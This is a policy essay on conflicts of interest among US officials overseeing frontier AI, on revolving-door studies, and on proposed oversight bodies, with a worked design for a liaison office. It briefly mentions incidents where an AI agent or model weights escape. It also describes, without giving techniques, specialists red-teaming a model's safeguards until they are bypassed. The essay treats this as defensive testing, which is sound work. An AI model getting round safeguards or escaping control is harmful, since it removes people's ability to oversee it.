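Burns did have a conflict of interest. Federal ethics rules normally require new officials to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency clears them to take part. President Biden had required his appointees to pledge two years, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Burns would probably have had to leave the testing of Anthropic's Mythos to a deputy during the months when the government was more worried about Mythos than about any other model.

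Politics still looks like the better explanation. Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department in court at the time. Goldman thinks the company's hiring of several former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the testing centre's first director, may have damaged its relations with Trump's technology advisers. Mitchell, Goldman and Hansen do not mention any discussion of shares or recusal, the first things an ethics lawyer would have asked about. The centre already employed Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, so a past job at a frontier developer was not disqualifying in itself.

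Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September "We trust Anthropic" and explained that the company had "done what we asked". A former employee's ties to the company would not explain the return of his trust, because they would have been much the same in April and September.

By contrast, the administration let David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, keep hundreds of investments in technology companies while he shaped policy for the industry.

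### What the law forbids

The main US law on conflicts of interest is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the federal code. It bars executive-branch officials from taking a substantial part in a "particular matter" if they know that the outcome will directly affect their own finances. The ban also applies if the outcome will affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or any company they are negotiating a job with. A violation can be punished by up to a year in prison, or up to five if it is wilful.

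A particular matter can be a contract, a licence or a rule for a single industry. Suspending Fable 5 would be one, and so would testing requirements for the few companies that build frontier models. A general policy of encouraging Americans to use AI would not be, although it might make AI investors much richer.

Officials may own small amounts of stock in listed companies, generally up to $15,000 in a company directly involved in a matter they are working on. The exemption does not cover shares in private companies, which Anthropic was when Burns left it. An official with even a modest number of Anthropic shares would therefore have needed to sell them, stand aside or get a waiver.

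A waiver is written permission to take part despite a conflict. Whoever appointed the official can grant one after deciding that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the official's work. The test is looser for members of advisory committees, who can get a waiver if the government's need for their services outweighs the conflict.

Many outside experts serve as special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365. They can keep their private jobs and salaries, but section 208 still applies to them. According to a Justice Department opinion in the Knight Institute's *Waiver of the Application of Conflict of Interest Laws*, members of a presidential commission on nuclear forces needed a waiver before taking part in any matter that affected their finances or their employers', and the president's counsel could grant it.

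A separate law, section 207, permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case or contract in which they played a substantial part. It also bars former senior officials from lobbying their old agency on any matter for a year. Former officials can still take a job at a company they oversaw. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, but no such rule covers the government scientists who test AI models.

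### David Sacks and his waivers

Sacks founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and kept working there after Trump appointed him. When Trump named him, Fortune (2024) explained that Sacks would not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets but would have to recuse himself from matters that affected them.

Sacks and his firm divested more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, including at least $85 million of his own, according to Weiss (2025). Axios (2025) reported that he was also selling stakes in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta.

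White House lawyers issued two waivers for the rest. The cryptocurrency waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability" in that industry, meaning rules and policies that apply to its companies as a group. The Lever pointed out that a month earlier, Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules.

The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 708 remaining technology investments in the disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had listed only 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware, although 41 of those 438 companies had "AI" in their names. White House lawyers wrote that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in any important way but probably would at some point.

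Sacks's spokeswoman said that the story of a conflict of interest was false, that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which types of AI company he should sell, and that the job had cost him money. The White House said he had sold, or begun to sell, more than 99% of the holdings that might raise a concern. That figure is hard to assess because the filings omit the value of what he kept and the dates of his sales. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

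The waiver test favours the rich. Ethics regulations let officials weigh a holding against its owner's total wealth, so a stake that would disqualify an ordinary civil servant can seem trivial for a billionaire. This is partly reasonable, since a billionaire may not care about an extra $100,000. But a venture capitalist's hundreds of small stakes rise in value together when government policy benefits the whole industry.

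The 130-day limit was just as hard to apply. In September 2025 the Office of Senator Warren (2025) published a letter asking Sacks how many days he had worked. Lawmakers began asking 165 business days after his appointment, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. He may not have worked all of those days. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee, Sacks had said he wanted to spend half his time in Washington. That would be about 125 working days a year, just under the limit, but part of a day generally counts as a whole one. Special government employees keep their own count, and nobody is responsible for removing them when they reach 130.

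Sacks left the post in March 2026, saying that his time as a special government employee had run out. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory committee of industry and academic experts, according to Reuters. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) had named its first members the day before. The president picks the council's members, whereas JASON chooses its own.

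Sacks remained influential. In June he gave the fullest public account of the government's case against Anthropic. In September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser and quoted him as saying of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". By November Trump had asked the council for a report on the technology's risks, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. That month *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) found that two senior executives at Craft were directors of a political group that campaigns against AI regulation.

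Nobody has shown that Sacks's investments changed his advice. In 2025 he argued for selling American AI chips widely abroad, which suited Nvidia, whose chief executive he had got to know well. Some White House colleagues worried that China would gain access to the chips. Sacks may simply have believed that spreading American technology was the best way to compete. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposes him on AI, told NPR that Sacks's judgement bothered him more than the conflicts of interest. If Bannon is right, requiring Sacks to sell all his shares would have changed little.

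### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, a rank that usually takes well over a decade of service to reach. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI and an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, a newer AI company. The Army called the unit Detachment 201 and wanted its members to advise on how soldiers could use commercial technology.

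The executives kept their jobs and had to serve in the Army about 120 hours a year. Federal law treats reserve officers on active duty solely for training as special government employees, so they are subject to section 208, which counts an employer's interests as the officer's own. The Army told *The Wall Street Journal* that the four would not work on projects involving their employers or pass information to them.

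The Army gained people who knew what AI systems could then do, which few career officers knew. Barring them from working on their employers' contracts addressed the most obvious conflict of interest. But their most valuable advice was likely to be general, such as whether the Army should buy commercial AI systems or build its own. All four executives' companies would gain if the Army bought more, yet such advice may be too broad to count as a particular matter.

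An executive also returns to his company knowing what the Army needs. Three days after the ceremony, the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The negotiations must have begun well before Weil joined the Army, and there is no sign that he influenced them, but a rival bidder had no way to check. The FBI had a similar arrangement with the telephone analysts in its offices, but they were junior staff who came to see things as the FBI did. A chief technology officer who advises generals for three weeks a year is more likely to influence them than to be influenced by them.

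### Staff on someone else's payroll

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profit organisations, and state and local governments. The home institution usually keeps paying the person's salary, and the agency may reimburse it. Companies cannot lend staff under this law, but their investors can fund the institutions that do.

Jason Matheny, a senior official in the Biden White House, used the law to bring in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown paid Buchanan and the government reimbursed it every month. The centre got nearly all its funding from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's money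 came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

Buchanan went on to help design restrictions on advanced chip exports to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies about staff appointed under the Act, arguing that AI companies were using them to shape policy "from the inside" and hold back competition.

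Buchanan told the *Washington Examiner* that he had broken no rules and had taken orders only from Biden and his top aides. He also pointed out that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts. The *Examiner* concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, so shared views do not show that the donor is giving instructions.

The evidence for Cruz's charge is weak in Buchanan's case. The government paid his salary, and his link to Anthropic runs through a university centre, a foundation and a donor with other interests. Anthropic was also only a few months old when he arrived. But Cruz was reasonable to worry about who gets into government. If one foundation pays for much of the training and many of the jobs in a small field, officials will hear the concerns it favours more often, even if every person it supports is honest. Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic stake,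 reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

The same issue is more serious for fellowships that the government does not reimburse. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funded, has placed fellows with AI expertise in congressional offices and federal agencies. Because its salaries and staff budgets are small, Congress has relied on such fellowships since the 1970s, when scientific societies began to pay for scientists to work there. If Congress refused outside money, a senator might have no technical adviser on AI, rather than a neutral one, and would then depend more on company lobbyists.

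### Do officials favour future employers?

Economists have studied the "revolving door", the movement of people between government and the industries it oversees, by following officials' careers. Their results seem to conflict.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) studies US patent examiners. Examiners who leave the patent office often join law firms that file applications for inventors. The paper compares how an examiner treated applications from a future employer with how the same examiner treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that employer. Examiners approved over 10% more of the future employer's applications. They were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. The resulting patents drew fewer citations in later patents, which suggests they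 were weaker.

By contrast, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that civil cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, were on average tougher when the SEC lawyers on them later moved to private law firms. The opposite was true in some smaller groups of cases. The paper traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

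*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) uses the published CVs of thousands of bank regulators to study their career moves. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if they earned those jobs by going easy on banks. The paper suggests that strict and complicated rules make banks want people who understand them. That could also give regulators a reason to make rules more complicated than necessary.

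All three results can be true because the officials had different ways of impressing an employer. A law firm with a patent application gains directly from a lenient examiner, and hardly anyone else looks closely at one approval among hundreds of thousands. An SEC lawyer's work is public, and a firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who was good at bringing cases against them, so the lawyer impresses the firm more by winning than by agreeing to easy settlements.

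The studies also measure different things. The SEC data cover only cases that the agency decided to bring, so they would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation to help a future employer. The banking study shows when regulators moved but not how they treated any particular bank. Lawyers who leave for well-paid jobs may also have been better than their colleagues from the start, and not because of the incentive.

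The prospect of a later job outside government could make testers of AI models either more or less rigorous. A tester who publishes a rigorous evaluation builds a reputation with developers and universities. If the evaluation stays confidential, only the government and the developer know how rigorous it was, and the developer may be the tester's next employer. CAISI has mostly stopped publishing judgements of American models, which puts its staff closer to the position of the patent examiners.

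Employers also pay for contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by about 24%, although the lobbyist knew as much about policy as before. Employers can likewise pay former AI officials for their government contacts, which helps explain why cooling-off laws restrict contact with old colleagues.

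These studies provide little evidence about Burns, because they follow people leaving government and he was entering it. None of them concerns AI.

### Divestment, recusal and exclusion

Most people who understand frontier models in detail learned about them at the companies that build them. Those companies pay partly in shares, so many of these people also have a financial stake in them. The government can require them to sell the shares, keep them away from certain decisions or refuse to hire them.

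Divestment, or selling the shares, removes the financial stake completely, but it can be expensive. People who leave a company usually lose the shares they have not yet earned, and a private company may restrict sales of the rest. Full-time officials whom the government orders to sell can postpone the capital gains tax if they put the money into Treasury bonds or broad funds. Special government employees cannot, which discourages part-time advisers like Sacks from selling, though Congress could easily change this rule.

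Recusal is less of a burden on the official but more of one on the agency. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a director who is recused from matters involving one of them misses a large share of the work. A test result for one company's model may also affect its rivals, so it is not always clear where the recusal should stop. Recusal works best for a team member whose work a competent colleague can take over, and worst for the person in charge.

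Outsiders can easily check whether officials with ties to AI companies have been excluded, but exclusion also gives up their expertise, and that loss may matter more than it seems. In the model of biased reporting, a well-informed decision maker with a small bias did better than a neutral one who relied on the company. A former researcher who has sold all their shares plausibly has a small enough bias, but an executive still on the company's payroll probably does not.

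| Tie to a company | Divestment | Recusal | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Removes the stake | Keeps the official away from the most affected decisions | Avoids the problem |
| Friends and shared outlook | No effect | Helps only with decisions about that company | Avoids the problem, but loses the expertise |
| Hope of a future job | No effect | Applies only once job talks begin | No effect |

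The hope of a future job at an AI company is the hardest tie to deal with, because officials who have never worked for one can have it too. Elizabeth Kelly came to the testing centre from the White House and joined Anthropic after she left. Goldman does not suggest that she favoured the company in office, but a ban on former company staff would not have applied to her. A longer cooling-off period would have applied, but it would also have made the post less attractive to anyone who expected to work in AI afterwards. The government could offset this by paying officials for part of the waiting period, which would cost little for an office as small as CAISI.

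The best approach for former employees such as Burns is probably to make them sell their shares before they start and have a named deputy handle decisions about their old company for a year. The administration could have announced those terms in April 2026. It would then have had a director who understood Mythos but could not rule on it, and critics could have judged the arrangement by whether he kept to it.

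## Proposed liaison arrangements and one design worked through

Rules on shareholding and recusal apply to individual officials. Between July and November 2026, AI executives and policy groups proposed broader changes, mostly to who examines models before release and who pays the examiners.

### Who should examine the models

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu criticises Executive Order 14409, the June order on early review of advanced models. The order lets the director of the NSA set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for the government. Their contracts restrict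 outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that another assessor would add time and expense, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

The centres have no stake in a developer's success, but they need the Pentagon's goodwill. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and sponsors one of the four centres Liu names. After the Pentagon's treatment of JASON, an assessor that contradicted the NSA could reasonably worry about its next contract.

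In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access an employee has (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, though that arrangement did not stop Carmen Segarra's superiors from blocking her finding about Goldman Sachs. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

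At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed writing the idea into law, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the proposal would bar a new model from helping to develop its successor for 60 to 90 days and let the government block training or releases. A legal duty would remove one weakness that Gyges found in METR's position, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

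David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that build many small, specialised models cannot. Stigler's theory gives the charge some support, but how well the charge holds depends on whom the law covers. Anthropic (2026) had applied the duties in its June policy framework to frontier developers, which would spare most small companies. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) pointed out that a fixed threshold would gradually reach smaller firms as today's most advanced capabilities become ordinary. Ball would regulate particular companies instead of models above a threshold. Safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

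Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the September essay because of who wrote it. Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has since written that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. This suggests he is sincere, but his sincerity does not justify letting the leading company write the rules.

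Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks each frontier developer to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. It also asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and enough access to models. But a developer that hires its own evaluator can still choose the most lenient one that meets the standards.

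In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. The industry would fund it, and most of its board would be independent. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman broadly agreed on outside testing and American leadership.

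ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* doubted that foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only incentive was access to the US market. China wants a global organisation open to every country. Developer funding is a problem even within the United States. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can overrule it, but AI has no regulator with comparable powers. Until Congress creates one, the watchdog that developers pay for would answer mainly to its own board.

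### Carrying information between rivals

A developer that finds a new danger may want to warn its competitors, but competition law makes lawyers nervous about such contacts. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the possible offences, including agreements to restrict output and exchanges of commercially sensitive information. Even a weak legal case might deter companies from cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, has had an information-sharing agreement among its members since March 2025, but has published few details of how it works.

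Ball concludes that a third party, public or private, has to carry the information. Under Ball's wider plan, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, so Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing by lowering their standards.

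A message between developers can be unlawful even if it goes through an intermediary. If an intermediary told one developer that another planned to delay a release, and both then delayed, a court could treat the intermediary as part of an illegal agreement. It would be safer for the intermediary to pass on technical warnings and leave out release dates, prices and product plans.

### A liaison office for five developers

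The proposals mostly specify who examines a model. An office that passes on the results also needs rules for its staff, records and response times. All numbers in the following design are illustrative.

A statute would create the office as a separate federal body, outside the White House and the NSA. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. The office's staff would be public employees, so the criminal law on conflicts of interest would cover them. Congress would provide half of the $30 million annual budget, and the five developers would provide the rest through a compulsory levy of $3 million a year each, fixed for five years. Under this arrangement, neither Congress nor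 a developer could easily punish the office for a finding.

Two board members would come from the developers, two from government agencies and one from each party in Congress. The board would appoint a director for a five-year term. Courts might not let Congress bar the president from firing the director, but the statute could require the president to send Congress written reasons for the firing.

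The office would employ 40 people. Ten would be liaisons to the developers, two for each, and five others would each work with one agency. Twelve specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology would repeat the developers' tests, and eight people would handle law, records and security. The remaining five would staff an emergency desk. Covering it around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and the fifth person allows for leave. At an average of $350,000 in pay and benefits, staff would cost $14 million, leaving $16 million for computing, secure rooms and other expenses.

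A liaison could spend at most three years with one developer, a shorter limit than the NRC sets for its inspectors. The two liaisons to each company would start 18 months apart, so one would always know it well. Staff, their spouses and their minor children could not own shares in any of the five developers. Recruits would have to sell their shares before starting, which would rule out some people whose former employer restricts sales. Former employees of a developer could not work on matters involving it for a year and could never be its liaison. Anyone leaving the office would have to wait a year before joining any of the five, and would receive half pay during that year. If six people left each year and received $150,000 each, this would cost $900,000, or 3% of the budget.

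Every liaison, specialist and desk officer would have a top-secret clearance. Each developer would have at least three cleared employees, one of whom would always be on call and able to restrict a model without waiting for the chief executive.

Liaisons would report to a head of operations at the office, and specialists to a chief scientist. Neither manager could change what the other's staff had written. All messages would go into one log that shows each message's time, evidence and readers, and staff would write up telephone calls within a day. Anyone could add a dissent. Developers would also enter each test for dangerous capabilities in a register before running it and add the result afterwards.

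| Level | What has happened | Company tells the office within | Office tells agencies within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test shows a modest gain in a dangerous ability, and the safeguards hold | 5 days | One month, in a summary |
| 2 | A test shows that the model without safeguards could help cause serious harm | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | Harm is under way, or an AI agent or the model's weights have escaped | 2 hours | 30 minutes |

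After a level 2 report, agencies would have 24 hours to reply and 10 days to ask for a delay. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a deadline makes a review only as strong as the agency's capacity, because a developer can release its model if the agency runs late. Under this design, a developer could still release its model after a missed deadline, but only with the disputed ability blocked, and the office would publicly report that the agency was late.

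The office would publish its staff's names and financial interests from the start, and the number of reports and missed deadlines every quarter. It would publish a summary of each level 2 case within 30 days of the model's release, and of each level 3 case within 30 days of the incident. Companies could ask the office to remove trade secrets. The office would decide whether to agree, mark each removal and state whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, as METR was able to do in its assessment of Anthropic. Most of the log would become public after three years.

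### A dangerous capability, 21 days before release

Suppose one of the five developers is testing a model 21 days before release. With its safeguards off, the model writes working attacks on a common industrial controller, a small computer that runs pumps and valves. It succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, exploiting three different software flaws. The previous model never succeeded.

| Hour | Towards government | Towards the company |
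|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testers see the result and tell the employee on call | |
| 5 | The company reports to the office and proposes level 1, because the model with safeguards refused all 200 similar requests | The emergency desk confirms receipt and calls the company's two liaisons |
| 9 | A specialist sees 5 successes in 20 new attempts and rates the case level 2; the office sends both ratings to the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's testing centre | The office shows the company exactly what it sent |
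| 20 | The company gives the testing centre access to the model without safeguards | The centre returns questions about how the attacks work |
| 30 | | The NSA sends the office a classified reply, rating the case level 3 and asking for a 60-day delay |
| 33 | The office asks the NSA which of the three flaws its evidence concerns | Two cleared employees read part of the reply; engineers get unclassified instructions |
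| 36 | The company disputes the rating and asks for a panel | The NSA confirms that its evidence concerns one flaw |

The NSA knows that a foreign group is using one of the flaws, but revealing how it knows could expose a source. The company's cleared employees learn that the flaw is being used, but not who is using it or how the NSA found out. Colleagues without clearances learn only that they must treat the flaw as urgent and keep the test files offline, and that a cleared colleague knows more of the reason. The chief executive may also lack a clearance, and would then have to take a subordinate's word for it.

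The office's specialist can see both the company's test log and the full classified reply, and so notices that the NSA's evidence covers one flaw while its request would hold back the whole model. The office reports the flaw to GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, which contacts the controller's maker.

The three ratings differ partly because the two sides are rating different things. A panel with one specialist each from the company, the NSA and the office reports at hour 60, within its 24-hour limit. It rates the flaw level 3 because someone is using it, and the model level 2 because nobody outside the company has it. The NSA's specialist dissents, arguing that releasing the model would give the same ability to many more attackers.

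That argument depends on whether the safeguards would hold, which the panel can test. Four specialists spend 48 hours trying to get past them and succeed after 19 hours. The company withdraws its level 1 rating, blocks requests of this kind and trains a stronger filter. A second 48-hour attempt ends on day 10 without success.

The Commerce Department must now decide whether to ask for a delay. The office describes the likely effects of releasing on time, waiting a week and waiting 60 days, without recommending one. Commerce asks for a week, and the company agrees. The controller's maker issues a fix on day 15, and the company releases the model on day 28. By day 58 the office publishes a summary that includes the NSA's dissent but leaves out the controller's name, because some operators have not yet installed the fix.

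### Where the design might fail

The company in this example reported within five hours, but another might keep quiet. Suppose a week's delay would cost it $50 million, and it sees a one-in-five chance of the office discovering the omission. A fine would have to exceed $250 million to make reporting cheaper. If the chance were one in twenty, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, which is enough in the first case but not in the second.

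The chance of detection therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. The register would help, because a test with no result would stand out. Engineers could also report to the office, which would remove their names from the reports and could ask the other four developers whether their models have the same ability. None of this would catch a company that avoids running the test, so the statute would also need to specify which tests developers must run.

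Leaks by officials would be harder to stop. The log would show who had opened each document, and each reader's copy could differ slightly in wording, so that a published passage could be traced to its source. US law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. But an official who describes a result in conversation leaves no copy to trace. The office would have to tell the company about any leak within a day, even an embarrassing one, because a company that found out from a newspaper would probably share only the legal minimum afterwards. Officials who believe that their superiors are hiding a danger would need a lawful outlet, such as the congressional committees that oversee the office.

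Suppose instead that a minister wants the office to change "level 2" to "level 1" before a summit. The specialist's rating would already be in the log, with copies at the company and three agencies. The minister could attach a written disagreement or let the release go ahead anyway, but could not edit the finding. This protects the finding better than the New York Fed's procedures protected Segarra's. A determined minister would therefore try to influence the next rating before anyone wrote it down, or press the president to replace the director. The office could publish how often ratings changed after a specialist's first entry, but this would expose the pressure only after it had worked.

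Finally, the company might offer its liaison a job at three times the salary. The liaison and the company would each have to report the approach within two working days, so it would stay hidden only if both failed to report it. The liaison would stand aside immediately, and the second liaison to that company would take over. A specialist who had never worked with the company would recheck the departing liaison's ratings from the previous six months. However, neither party would have to report a hint, and a company could wait until the year was over to make its offer. The office could make leniency less useful to a job seeker by publishing the liaisons' ratings under their names once a case is closed, so that other employers could see who had been rigorous.
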